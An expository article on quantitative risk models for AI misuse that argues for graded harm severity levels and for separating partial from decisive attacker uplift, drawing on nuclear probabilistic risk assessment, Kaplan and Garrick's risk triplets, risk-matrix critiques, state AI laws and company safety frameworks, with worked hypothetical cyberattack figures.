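# Graded harm severity and partial attacker uplift in AI misuse risk models

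## What a yes-or-no top event leaves out

A risk model for AI misuse estimates how likely people are to cause harm with the help of an AI system, and how bad that harm would be. Developers and governments use such models to decide whether to release a system, what safeguards to add and how much remaining risk to accept. The methods come from engineering, especially the nuclear industry. A typical model ends in one event that either happens or doesn't, such as "an attack succeeds" or "a catastrophe occurs". A graded model replaces that event with several ordered levels of harm. It also records how much the AI system helped the attacker, which can range from saving a little time to making the attack possible.

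### Two AI systems with the same chance of a successful attack

In a hypothetical case, a criminal group tries to shut down a company's computers and demand money to restore them. An attempt succeeds if the group gets into the company's systems and the defenders then fail to stop it before those systems go down. Suppose that without the AI system being assessed, the group gets in on 10% of attempts, and the defenders fail to stop it half the time once it is in. The baseline risk is then 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 per attempt.

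A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* tells the analyst to define the undesired state first and then look for all the realistic ways it could occur. Every event is either true or false, and logic gates join the events, with an AND gate where all the causes must occur and an OR gate where any one is enough. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives a successful terrorist attack on a nuclear plant as a possible top event, with a forced breach of security or the radicalization of an employee among the causes.

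Suppose the criminal group now has one of two AI systems, A or B. With either one, it gets in on 20% of attempts, and the defenders still fail half the time, so the chance of success rises to 0.10. The change from the baseline is the uplift, meaning whatever attackers attempt, achieve or damage only because of the AI system. On the fault tree, A and B have the same uplift because each doubles the probability of the top event.

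The difference appears only in what happens after the attack succeeds. To model that, an analyst needs an event tree, which branches forward from a starting event to different end states. Here the starting event is a successful attack, and the branches represent how far the outage spreads. Suppose there are three end states: a minor outage costing $100,000, a serious one costing $2 million, and a widespread one that also takes down the company's customers and costs $50 million. The probabilities below are per attempt.

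| | Minor | Serious | Widespread | Any success | Expected harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.05 | $12,600 |
| System A | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.10 | $29,000 |
| System B | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.10 | $566,000 |

Expected harm, in the last column, is each outcome's probability multiplied by its amount of harm, added up over all outcomes. For System B, minor outages contribute $6,000, serious ones $60,000 and widespread ones $500,000. B's expected harm is almost twenty times A's, and nearly all of the gap comes from widespread outages, which follow one attempt in a hundred.

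The unit matters too. *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter from TU Delft, expresses the expected value of damage in a unit such as euros per year, because the probability is per year. The table's figures are per attempt. At 200 attempts a year, expected harm with System A is $5.8 million a year. If A also draws in new groups and the number of attempts doubles, expected annual harm doubles, while the probability that any one attempt succeeds stays at 0.10.

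### Why "catastrophe" is no better

Raising the threshold so that the top event is "a catastrophe", defined as harm of $50 million or more, separates the two systems, with B scoring 0.010 and A scoring zero. But the baseline also scores zero, so System A is rated exactly as safe as no AI, although it more than doubles the expected harm of each attempt and adds about $3.3 million in damage a year at 200 attempts a year. With a threshold of $1 billion, System B scores zero as well. Under any threshold, harm just below it counts for nothing, and harm just above it counts as much as harm a hundred times larger.

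Someone with limited time may still reasonably draw such a line, so as to focus only on the worst outcomes and leave ordinary crime to the police. But that is a choice about priorities, and a yes-or-no top event hides it in a definition. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that people who decide to ignore a rare but grave event should at least do so explicitly. The same standard seems fair for common, moderate harm.

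A yes-or-no event also gives a distorted picture of safeguards, the measures meant to reduce misuse, such as training a model to refuse requests or banning accounts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) names two ways to reduce risk, which are to make a bad event less likely or to reduce its consequences. Suppose a safeguard on System B reduces consequences by turning every widespread outage into a serious one. Expected harm drops from $566,000 to $86,000 per attempt, but the probability of "a successful attack" stays the same, so a risk model that measures only that probability shows no benefit from the safeguard.

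### Kaplan and Garrick's definition

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) already treated harm as graded in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They break a question about risk into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer to the first question is a scenario with a probability and an amount of damage. They write these as a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*) and define the risk as the set of all the triplets. For System B, the set includes (minor outage, 0.060, $100,000), (serious outage, 0.030, $2 million) and (widespread outage, 0.010, $50 million).

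The next step is to list the scenarios in order of increasing damage and add up the probabilities from the bottom of the list. Each running total is the exceedance probability, the probability that harm reaches that level or a higher one. For System B it is 0.010 for a widespread outage, 0.040 for a serious outage or worse, and 0.100 for any outage. For System A the same three numbers are 0, 0.010 and 0.100. Plotted against damage, each system's totals form a staircase. Kaplan and Garrick regard the staircase as an approximation to a smooth "risk curve", because each scenario is a category of many slightly different events.

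A yes-or-no top event corresponds to one point on the curve, and two curves can agree at that point but differ everywhere else. "An attack succeeds" corresponds to the left-hand end, where the curves for A and B happen to meet, and "a catastrophe occurs" corresponds to a point far to the right.

Expected harm also reduces the curve to a single number, and Kaplan and Garrick objected to treating that number as the risk itself. Multiplying probability by consequence can make a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance. A 50% chance of losing $100,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $50 million both have an expected value of $50,000, but a company can budget for the first and may not survive the second. Paté-Cornell similarly argues that expected value is useful to somebody who cares about average losses but insufficient for somebody who gives extra weight to the extremes. Kaplan and Garrick also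 draw crossing curves for two designs, one with more risk of small damage and the other with more risk of large damage, and deny that either risk is simply bigger. An analyst can force a ranking by assigning a value to each amount of damage and averaging, but this causes "a great loss of information". Expected harm is still worth calculating, but it should be reported with the exceedance probabilities behind it.

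Three further parts of their account carry over to misuse:

- Damage can have more than one dimension. Their example is a 1,000-mile train shipment of spent nuclear fuel, for which they tabulate the probability that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation. The chance that one or more people receive 1 mr or more (a small dose) is about 12 in a million. For 1,000 or more people receiving 1,000 mr or more, it is about 2.6 in a million. A misuse model could treat deaths and financial losses the same way.
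- No list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick add a category for everything the analyst has not thought of, and estimate its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. Decades of reactor operation make that fact informative. A few years of experience with rapidly changing AI systems make it much weaker evidence.
- The curve itself is uncertain. They therefore draw a family of curves, one of which might mark the frequencies that the analyst is 90% confident the true ones do not exceed.

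### How nuclear analysts go beyond core damage

The nuclear industry has for decades traced yes-or-no events through to graded consequences. Its method is probabilistic risk assessment, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls probabilistic safety assessment. The method has three levels, and each uses the results of the one before. These levels are stages of analysis, not bands of harm like severity levels.

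Level 1 begins with an initiating event, a disturbance to the plant such as a broken pipe. As the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains, analysts draw an event tree with a branch for each system that should respond, and a fault tree for each system showing how it might fail. (The NRC calls each of those systems a "top event", a phrase that means something different in fault trees.) Some paths through the event tree end in safe recovery and others in damage to the reactor core. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of the paths that end in core damage.

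An analyst can use that number to decide where the design or operating procedures need work, and whether the plant meets a target for core damage. The IAEA's *Development and application of level 1 probabilistic safety assessment* (2024) cites objectives of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for existing plants and one in 100,000 for future ones. But core damage is a yes-or-no event, so two plants can have the same core damage frequency even if only one plant's containment building would hold in the radioactive material.

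Level 2 picks up at core damage. The IAEA's *Development and application of level 2 probabilistic safety assessment* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Analysts group the core damage sequences into plant damage states, according to the plant conditions that determine how the accident will develop.
2. They follow each state forward through another event tree. Does the reactor vessel fail? Does the containment hold, leak or rupture? Do the sprays and filters work?
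3. They sort the end states of these trees, typically thousands, into perhaps tens of release categories, using features such as the timing of the release and the way in which the containment failed.
4. For a representative accident in each category they calculate the source term, meaning the amount, composition and timing of the radioactive material that escapes.

These results let an analyst judge whether the containment and other mitigation systems are good enough, write guidance for operators facing a severe accident, and check the plant against a limit on the frequency of large releases. The IAEA warns that grouping releases into categories requires simplifications that can add uncertainty, and it recommends checking that releases within a category do not vary too much. Sorting the results of cyberattacks into a few bands creates the same problem.

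Level 3 estimates how the release affects people and land. These effects depend on factors outside the reactor, including the wind, the rain, the number of people nearby and how quickly they leave. The analysis estimates injuries, cancers, contaminated land and economic costs, each with a frequency. These estimates can help analysts define emergency planning zones and compare emergency measures. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* notes that only a Level 3 analysis can estimate the risks of early death and of later death from cancer, which are the subject of the two health objectives in the agency's 1986 safety goal policy.

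Even so, full grading has remained the exception. According to the IAEA, analysts have carried out Level 1 and Level 2 work for almost all nuclear power plants, but Level 3 work only for some plants in some countries. This is evidence that a yes-or-no event can be enough for some decisions. Core damage frequency may be all an analyst needs to decide whether to improve a cooling system, but decisions about harm to the public require further analysis. The NRC's study of severe accident risk at five American plants, for example, reported core damage frequencies, containment performance, releases, off-site consequences and overall risk.

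Core damage works as a stopping point for analysis of ordinary water-cooled reactors because a severe release usually happens through it. It works poorly for other technology. The IAEA observes that "core melt" has no meaning for a molten salt reactor with liquid fuel, and in a draft plan for a Level 3 guide the IAEA (2025) suggests measuring off-site consequences for reactors where core damage might not be representative. AI misuse seems more like these newer reactors, because fraud, cyberattacks and weapons development share no obvious intermediate event that could serve as a proxy for the harm.

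The comparison is also limited because attackers, unlike failing pipes, choose their targets and can change plans when defences are added. The IAEA excludes malicious acts from its Level 1 guide. The National Academies report that the US Department of Homeland Security has nonetheless used event trees for nuclear terrorism, so the structure can include an adversary, though the probabilities are harder to justify.

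### Harm and help are separate scales

A risk model can grade how much an AI helps an attacker separately from how much harm results. Partial uplift makes an attempt easier or more likely to succeed but leaves a main obstacle in place. Decisive uplift removes the obstacle that would otherwise have stopped the attempt or limited its harm. Either kind of uplift can contribute to great or little harm.

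In a hypothetical example, an AI system lets novices who could never have got into a company's systems succeed on 30% of attempts, though they only ever cause minor outages. This help is decisive, and it adds $30,000 of expected harm per attempt. The same AI system helps a skilled group cause a widespread outage on 1.2% of its attempts, up from 1.0%. This help is partial, and it adds $100,000 per attempt. A test of what the system can do for a novice would catch the first effect but might miss the second. This is one reason to agree with *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) that capabilities are sources of risk and not the risk itself. The novices can still add more harm in total. If they make ten attempts for every skilled one, they add $300,000 of expected harm for every $100,000 from the skilled group.

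## Choosing the levels of harm

A severity level is a range of harm, such as "$10 million to $1 billion". Analysts fix the levels before they estimate any probabilities, because each probability in a graded model is the chance that an outcome will fall within a particular level. They choose the unit of harm and the number of levels, set the cut points between levels, and then test the result.

### Building a scale

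The unit of harm combines what the analyst counts, such as deaths, dollars or leaked records, with what the count covers, such as one attempt, one incident or one year. Dollars capture most of the harm from fraud, but they leave out the most important harm from an attack that shuts down a hospital, which is the harm to patients.

The right number of levels depends on the decisions the model has to support. Having only two reduces the model to a yes-or-no event, while having twenty means the analyst must estimate twenty probabilities, perhaps from a handful of past incidents. One test is whether anyone would act differently on learning that an outcome belonged one level higher. If a company would respond the same way to a $3 million outage and a $6 million one, a single level can cover both.

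Cut points belong where decisions change, for example where a legal duty begins or an insurance policy runs out. Analysts often set each cut point at ten or a hundred times the last, mainly because losses vary so much. If a scale split the range from zero to $10 billion into ten equal bands, a $100,000 outage would fall in the same band as a $900 million one.

Another reason is that the estimates are rough. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands for both severity and likelihood where historical data are scarce, because an exact figure would imply false precision. An expert who can't choose between $20 million and $60 million may still be confident that the loss would be between $10 million and $100 million.

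Wide bands hide differences in harm, though. If a band runs from $10 million to $1 billion, a safeguard could cut a typical loss from $900 million to $20 million without moving it out of the band. The analyst therefore needs to record the typical harm in each band as well as the band's limits.

The finished scale must be ordered, exclusive and exhaustive. It is ordered if every outcome in a higher level is worse than every outcome in a lower one, exclusive if no outcome fits two levels, and exhaustive if every outcome fits at least one. Most mistakes can be found by checking three awkward cases: a loss exactly on a cut point, a loss far larger than any on record, and an attempt that does no harm.

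### Two scales for AI risk

AI risk has no standard severity scale. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the policies of governments and AI companies and found no common definition or scale for "intolerable" risks. They chose not to recommend a standard severity scale.

Wisakanto and colleagues use six Harm Severity Levels, from HSL-1 ("marginal but non-trivial") to HSL-6 ("globally catastrophic"). Each level has reference points in several dimensions, including deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Assessors can also consult example scenarios at each level, some in which an AI system does something harmful very well and others in which it fails at something useful. If team members disagree, they examine each other's reasoning and adopt the highest reasonable estimate to avoid understating the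 risk. This is sensible for screening, but it would raise any estimate of expected harm based on the results.

The research group MIT FutureTech used five levels of harm in a survey of experts on 24 AI risks. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the levels to show how likely they thought each one was between 2025 and 2030 if organizations and governments added no new AI-specific precautions. The group defined every level for ten categories of harm, two of which appear below.

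| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

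Asking experts to divide 100 points among the levels works well because it captures the whole spread of each expert's opinion. Suppose an expert gives the five levels, from least to most severe, 50, 25, 15, 8 and 2 points. Adding the points from the most severe level down gives the exceedance probabilities: 2% for catastrophic harm, 10% for severe harm or worse, and 25% for substantial harm or worse.

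But the scale fails two of the tests. It isn't exhaustive, because a loss of $50 billion is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5. It also isn't quite exclusive, since a loss of exactly $1 million fits both level 2 and level 3. The privacy wording has a similar overlap, because a breach affecting 500 people fits both level 2 (up to 1,000 people) and level 3 (up to 1 million). Experts could probably guess what the group meant, but an analyst who uses the bands in a calculation would have to fix them first, for example by starting level 5 at $10 billion.

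### The lines in law and in OpenAI's frameworks

Legislators and companies have mostly drawn a single line instead of a full scale. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two results:

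- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. On this wording, a cyberattack that people direct from start to finish does not seem to count, however much it costs, unless the model also escapes control. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could get in substantially similar form from public sources other than an AI model. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists another exemption, for risks that would result in a loss of equity value, such as a fall in a company's share price.

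New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has almost the same definition. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the later amendment, lowered the number of people to more than 50, adopted California's single-incident rule and list of conduct, and excluded lost equity value from property damage. The amended law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

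OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets a much higher threshold. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same dollar figure but referred only to "many individuals", without specifying a number.

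OpenAI may change that definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had crossed one of the framework's capability thresholds.

OpenAI also has a lower threshold for legal purposes. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it complies with laws such as California's. This framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI notes there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An attack that cost $20 billion would be far above the legal threshold but far below the Preparedness Framework's.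 A graded model can include both thresholds as cut points and report the probability of crossing each.

### Deaths against money

A scale that covers both deaths and money implies an exchange rate between them. The two state laws pair 50 people killed or seriously injured with $1 billion, or $20 million per person. OpenAI's definition of severe harm implies about $100 million per person, if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. On MIT FutureTech's scale, level 4 starts at about 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million per casualty. Level 5 starts at about a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death.

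An analyst who uses such a scale treats the two harms as equally grave, even though it's unlikely that anyone meant these figures to set an exchange rate between them. The analyst should check whether they would defend the implied rate.

MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level that applied when an incident causes both deaths and financial losses. This rule is simple, but it counts only the worst kind of harm, so one death and $90 million in losses get the same level as one death alone. The state laws have a similar gap, because an attack that killed 45 people and caused $900 million in damage would fall below both the death and damage thresholds.

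An analyst could instead convert deaths into money at a stated price and add everything up, which gives a single total and lets critics dispute the price. But many people will object to any price, and the conclusion may depend heavily on which one is used. Keeping a separate scale for each kind of harm seems the better default, much as Kaplan and Garrick kept the number of people exposed separate from the dose each received. If a decision requires one ranking, the analyst can convert at several prices and see whether the ranking changes.

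### One large incident or many small ones

A damage threshold for single incidents misses harm that accumulates. A hundred attacks in a year that each cause $50 million in damage add up to $5 billion, but none of them comes near a $1 billion threshold. A threshold for yearly totals would include them, but it could not distinguish a hundred moderate attacks from one disaster.

It's usually better to grade each incident and estimate the number of incidents separately. Those two estimates can be combined into a yearly total, but a yearly total alone doesn't show how large the incidents were. MIT FutureTech asked experts about harm over five years without specifying whether to consider the worst incident in that period or all the incidents combined, so two experts with identical beliefs could give different answers.

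Grading harm by incident requires a rule for what counts as a single incident. Suppose a criminal group shuts down 1,000 companies over a weekend through the same piece of software, and each company loses $1.5 million. If the analyst counts the losses together, they total $1.5 billion and belong near the top of most scales, but if the analyst counts them separately, each is an ordinary outage. The analyst should settle the rule before looking at the results, because changing it afterwards could move the same attack up or down by several levels.

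People can disagree about whether one loss of $1 billion is worse than 1,000 losses of $1 million. The single large loss may threaten a company's survival, cut off service to customers who had no part in the incident, and exceed what insurers or emergency services can handle. These are reasons to give extra weight to the highest harm levels.

Raman and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a definition of intolerable risk should include large-scale harm to society as well as single catastrophes. They expect the most probable "insidious" risks, such as large-scale discrimination, to come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical areas of life. Most of their examples of gradual harm aren't misuse, but fraud can build up in the same way. If a million people each lose $5,000, the total is $5 billion, although each loss would be "negligible" on MIT FutureTech's scale. The bottom level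 should therefore stay in the model, even if an analyst gives the top level extra weight.

### Why rank numbers are not amounts

Numbering the levels of harm 1, 2 and 3 only shows their order. The labels 1, 10 and 500 would show the same order but give different averages, so any average depends on which labels were chosen.

On MIT FutureTech's financial scale, a risk that is certain to cause a level 3 loss has the same average rank, 3, as a risk with an equal chance of causing a level 1 or a level 5 loss. The first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion, half of the smallest level 5 loss.

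The experts' points can be averaged because they are probabilities, which are amounts. If one expert gives level 5 a probability of 2% and another gives it 4%, the average is 3%. MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* places each of the 24 risks by its "expected severity", but no formula appears beside the chart. If that figure is an average of the rank numbers, two risks as different as the pair above would appear at the same point on the severity axis.

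Multiplying ranks causes a similar problem. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity, and users often score each cell by multiplying its two ranks. Suppose the likelihood ranks are 1 for less than 0.1% a year, 2 for 0.1% to 1%, 3 for 1% to 10%, and 4 for above 10%. The severity ranks below are MIT FutureTech's levels, and the three scenarios are hypothetical.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Ranks multiplied | Expected harm per year |
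|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scheme | 50% | $500,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $250,000 |
| Company outage | 5% | $50 million | 3 × 3 = 9 | $2.5 million |
| Regional outage | 0.5% | $5 billion | 2 × 4 = 8 | $25 million |

The company outage scores highest, although the regional outage has ten times its expected harm. The regional outage also has a hundred times the expected harm of the fraud scheme, but the two get the same score.

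*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a risk matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox found the worst errors where likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe outcomes are rarer. The scenarios in the table follow this pattern, and misuse risks probably often do.

Part of Cox's criticism no longer applies when each rank stands for a known range of quantities. In the table, one step in likelihood is a factor of ten and one step in severity is a factor of a hundred. An analyst can therefore count each severity step twice and add the ranks instead of multiplying them. The scores become 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 for the fraud scheme, 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 for the company outage and 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 for the regional outage. These scores put the three in the correct order, and each extra point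 means ten times the expected harm.

The method works this neatly because each scenario sits at the same relative position in its bands. Tying bands to quantities makes the arithmetic legitimate, but in general a cell still gives only a rough estimate of expected harm. A risk with likelihood rank 3 and severity level 3 could have an expected harm of $10,000 a year (1% of $1 million) or almost $10 million (nearly 10% of $100 million), nearly a thousandfold difference.

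Using a matrix to display risk estimates is safer than using it to calculate them. Wisakanto and colleagues' assessment tool produces a matrix that shows how many scenarios fall at each combination of severity and likelihood. The tool also logs every scenario and the reasoning behind its estimates, so someone who doubts a cell can check the scenarios in it.

### The levels for the running example

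The example for the rest of the analysis is an invented one, in which a developer wants to know how its AI system would change the harm from cyberattacks. The unit is the total financial loss, across all victims, from one attempt. There are three levels:

- Level 1: a loss below $10 million
- Level 2: a loss of at least $10 million but less than $1 billion
- Level 3: a loss of $1 billion or more

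The upper cut point is the money figure from the California and New York laws, but the example counts all financial loss, whether or not people direct the attack. The lower cut point is a hundred times smaller and separates losses that a large company can usually absorb from losses that may threaten its survival. The $100,000 and $2 million outages caused by Systems A and B are in level 1, and System B's $50 million outage is in level 2.

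The three levels are ordered by size of loss and don't overlap. Level 3 has no upper limit, so no loss is too large for the scale, but the analyst has to estimate an average loss within it. An attempt that causes no loss falls outside all three levels and has its own probability, so the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. The scale leaves out deaths and injuries, so a real assessment of attacks on hospitals or power grids would need a second scale for those.

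## Separating partial from decisive uplift

After setting the levels of harm, the analyst can consider how much the AI system helps the attacker. This help, or uplift, is an intermediate state in an event tree, while harm is an end state. Someone starts an attempt, the system helps or doesn't, the attempt succeeds or fails, and any financial loss comes last.

Decisive help from an AI system can still lead to almost no loss. A novice whom the system has equipped to attack a company may lose interest, get arrested, or pick a company that restores everything from backups within an hour. Partial help to a skilled group can add far more harm, as in the earlier example of widespread outages.

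A risk model should also attribute to the system only the harm that its users would not have caused without it. If a skilled group causes a level 3 loss on 2.0% of its attempts with the system and on 1.8% without it, the system accounts for only one in ten of the losses the group causes while using it.

### No, partial and decisive uplift

To place an attempt on the uplift scale, the analyst imagines the same attempt without the AI system. The attacker keeps their skill, money, time and other tools, including any other AI models they can access.

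There is no uplift if, without the AI system, the attempt would have been about as likely to succeed and would have caused about the same loss. Otherwise, the uplift is partial if a main obstacle remains and decisive if the system has removed it.

After recording partial uplift, the analyst still has to ask whether this attacker can get past the remaining obstacle alone. A skilled group may be able to, in which case the help adds to the harm, but a novice may not, and then the help mostly adds failed attempts.

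How much uplift an AI system gives also depends on the level of harm. Suppose a group can already shut down one company at a time, and an AI system lets it shut down hundreds at once. The system gives the group little or no uplift towards a level 1 loss but decisive uplift towards a level 3 loss. A label such as "decisive" therefore needs to specify the level of harm it applies to.

An attacker's chance of passing an obstacle without the system is rarely known to be zero, so the analyst needs cut-offs. One could count help as decisive if it raises that chance from below 1% to above 10%, and as no uplift if it changes the chance by less than a tenth of its baseline. Any other help would be partial. A ratio alone would not work as the test for decisive uplift, because an attacker whose chance rises tenfold from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 will still almost certainly fail.

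With these cut-offs, the same system can fall into all three states. The figures below are invented, and the obstacle is breaking into a well-defended company.

| Attacker | Chance without the system | Chance with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 15% | Decisive |
| Experienced criminal group | 10% | 20% | Partial |
| Government hacking unit | 90% | 91% | None |

Whether uplift counts as decisive can depend as much on the baseline as on the attacker. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if, among other conditions, the harmful outcome is "net new", meaning that it could not be achieved at that scale, by that kind of attacker or at that cost using existing tools without advanced AI, such as those available in 2021. A newly released model that is no better than one anybody can already download may give a novice decisive uplift over the tools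 of 2021, but it gives no uplift over what was available just before its release.

The recent baseline is the right one for estimating what a single release adds, but it can miss cumulative uplift. Ten developers could each match the last one, each report no uplift, and together leave novices far more capable than before. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could similarly let standards weaken collectively over time. An analyst can avoid the problem by reporting uplift against both baselines.

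### Attacker tiers

Since uplift depends on the attacker, a model needs a description of each kind of attacker. The most widely borrowed scale comes from the research organization RAND, which drew it up to assess who might steal an AI company's models. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists its five tiers of operational capacity (OC):

1. amateur attempts
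2. professional opportunistic efforts
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

RAND assigns resources to the tiers. A tier 2 attacker, for example, is one person proficient in information security who has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) adapted the tiers to attackers who use AI against other victims, and changed the assumptions about resources and skills to suit.

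Ranking attackers on a single scale assumes that skill, money and organization rise together, which leaves no obvious place for a rich amateur or a lone expert with no budget. Zhang instead proposes six separate attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Separate attributes are more useful for judging uplift because they help identify what an attacker lacks. An AI system that supplies expert knowledge could be decisive for a rich amateur who lacks only that, but do nothing for a lone expert who lacks money.

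*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study for the risk-management group SaferAI, modelled nine types of cyberattack across the five RAND attacker tiers to test whether AI helps the weakest attackers most. It estimated that the best AI of October 2025 would raise expected annual losses in seven of the nine. Amateurs sending fraudulent messages had the largest proportional increase, but the study otherwise found no clear link between an attacker's tier and the amount of uplift.

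Estimated losses even fell for two types, top-tier espionage and the extortion of large companies by organized criminals. One explanation is that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Another is that the estimates were flawed. Human experts estimated uplift for only one of the nine types, and language models prompted to act as experts estimated it for the other eight. In some cases the language models' ranges were much narrower than the baseline ranges, which pulled the averages down. The apparent lack of a pattern is therefore weak evidence, but it is enough reason to estimate uplift separately for each tier.

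### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues calculate expected annual harm by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They define two kinds of uplift as ratios:

Efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI ÷ probability of success at baseline

Volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, at baseline)

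Suppose ten groups each make 20 attempts a year and succeed 5% of the time, which gives ten successful attacks a year. With AI, there are 15 groups, each makes 24 attempts a year, and 10% succeed. The success rate doubles, so efficacy uplift is 2. Attempts rise from 200 to 360, so volume uplift is 1.8. Successful attacks therefore rise by a factor of 2 × 1.8 = 3.6, to 36 a year. Efficacy uplift can also increase volume uplift, because a better chance of success may attract more attackers.

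Efficacy uplift treats success as a yes-or-no event, so, like any yes-or-no top event, it doesn't distinguish between levels of harm. Systems A and B, from the first example, both have an efficacy uplift of 2. But A raises the probability of a serious outage or worse from 0.004 to 0.010, an uplift of 2.5, while B raises it to 0.040, an uplift of 10. In a graded model, the analyst should calculate one ratio for each level of harm.

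The ratios are also misleading when AI brings in a new kind of attacker. Suppose skilled groups still make 200 attempts a year and succeed on 5% of them, but AI prompts novices to make another 800 attempts, of which 1% succeed. Successful attacks rise from ten to 18, but the overall success rate falls from 5% to 1.8%, an efficacy uplift of 0.36. AI appears to have made attackers worse, although no one's ability has declined. Calculating the ratios separately for each tier of attacker avoids this problem.

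For the clearest cases of decisive uplift, neither ratio works. If novices never attempted a certain attack before, the baseline is zero and the ratio has no value. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and point out that estimating how many people would start making a new kind of attack is a different task from estimating how much an existing attack would grow. Anterola and colleagues use a difference instead:

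Added harm = (attempts × probability × damage, with AI) − (attempts × probability × damage, at baseline)

If AI leads novices to make ten attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of causing $500 million in damage, the first term is $100 million and the second is zero. The difference is $100 million a year, regardless of the baseline for other attackers. The number of attempts is still a guess, but the calculation makes it explicit.

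The third kind, target uplift, is the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. Murray and colleagues give no simple equation for it. They compared attacks on small and large victims in two settings to see whether AI would shift attackers towards the large ones. They found no clear sign of a shift in extortion by organized criminals, since the number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly at all for large ones. More capable groups attacking infrastructure did seem to move towards large targets once AI could do every task in the tests used, but successful attacks grew more slowly on those targets than on small ones.

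Target uplift can raise expected harm while lowering the chance of success. If a group switches from small companies (a 10% chance of causing $1 million in damage) to large ones (a 4% chance of causing $50 million), it fails more often, but its expected harm per attempt rises from $100,000 to $2 million. A risk model that measured only the chance of success would show a lower risk.

AI can also increase the damage from an attack on the same target, for example by helping to prolong an outage. Murray and colleagues include damage per attack as a factor but don't name this increase separately. The table shows which part of the calculation each channel changes.

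| Channel | What changes directly | Probability or severity |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The chance that an attempt succeeds | Probability per attempt |
| Volume | The number of attempts | Probability per year |
| Target | Who the victims are | Severity, and often probability per attempt |
| Damage per attack | The loss when an attempt succeeds | Severity |

More attempts make a level 3 loss in a given year more likely, even though they don't make any one attack worse. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a level 3 loss, the chance of at least one in a year is about 18% with 200 attempts and 30% with 360.

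None of the four factors consistently explained most of the change in the SaferAI models, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. This is a reason to be careful with models that leave out AI's effect on one of the factors. In their central calculation, Anterola and colleagues let AI increase the number of attempts and, for the lower three tiers of attacker, the chance of success, but they hold damage per successful attack fixed. If AI also makes successful attacks more damaging, their figure for damage per successful attack will be too low.

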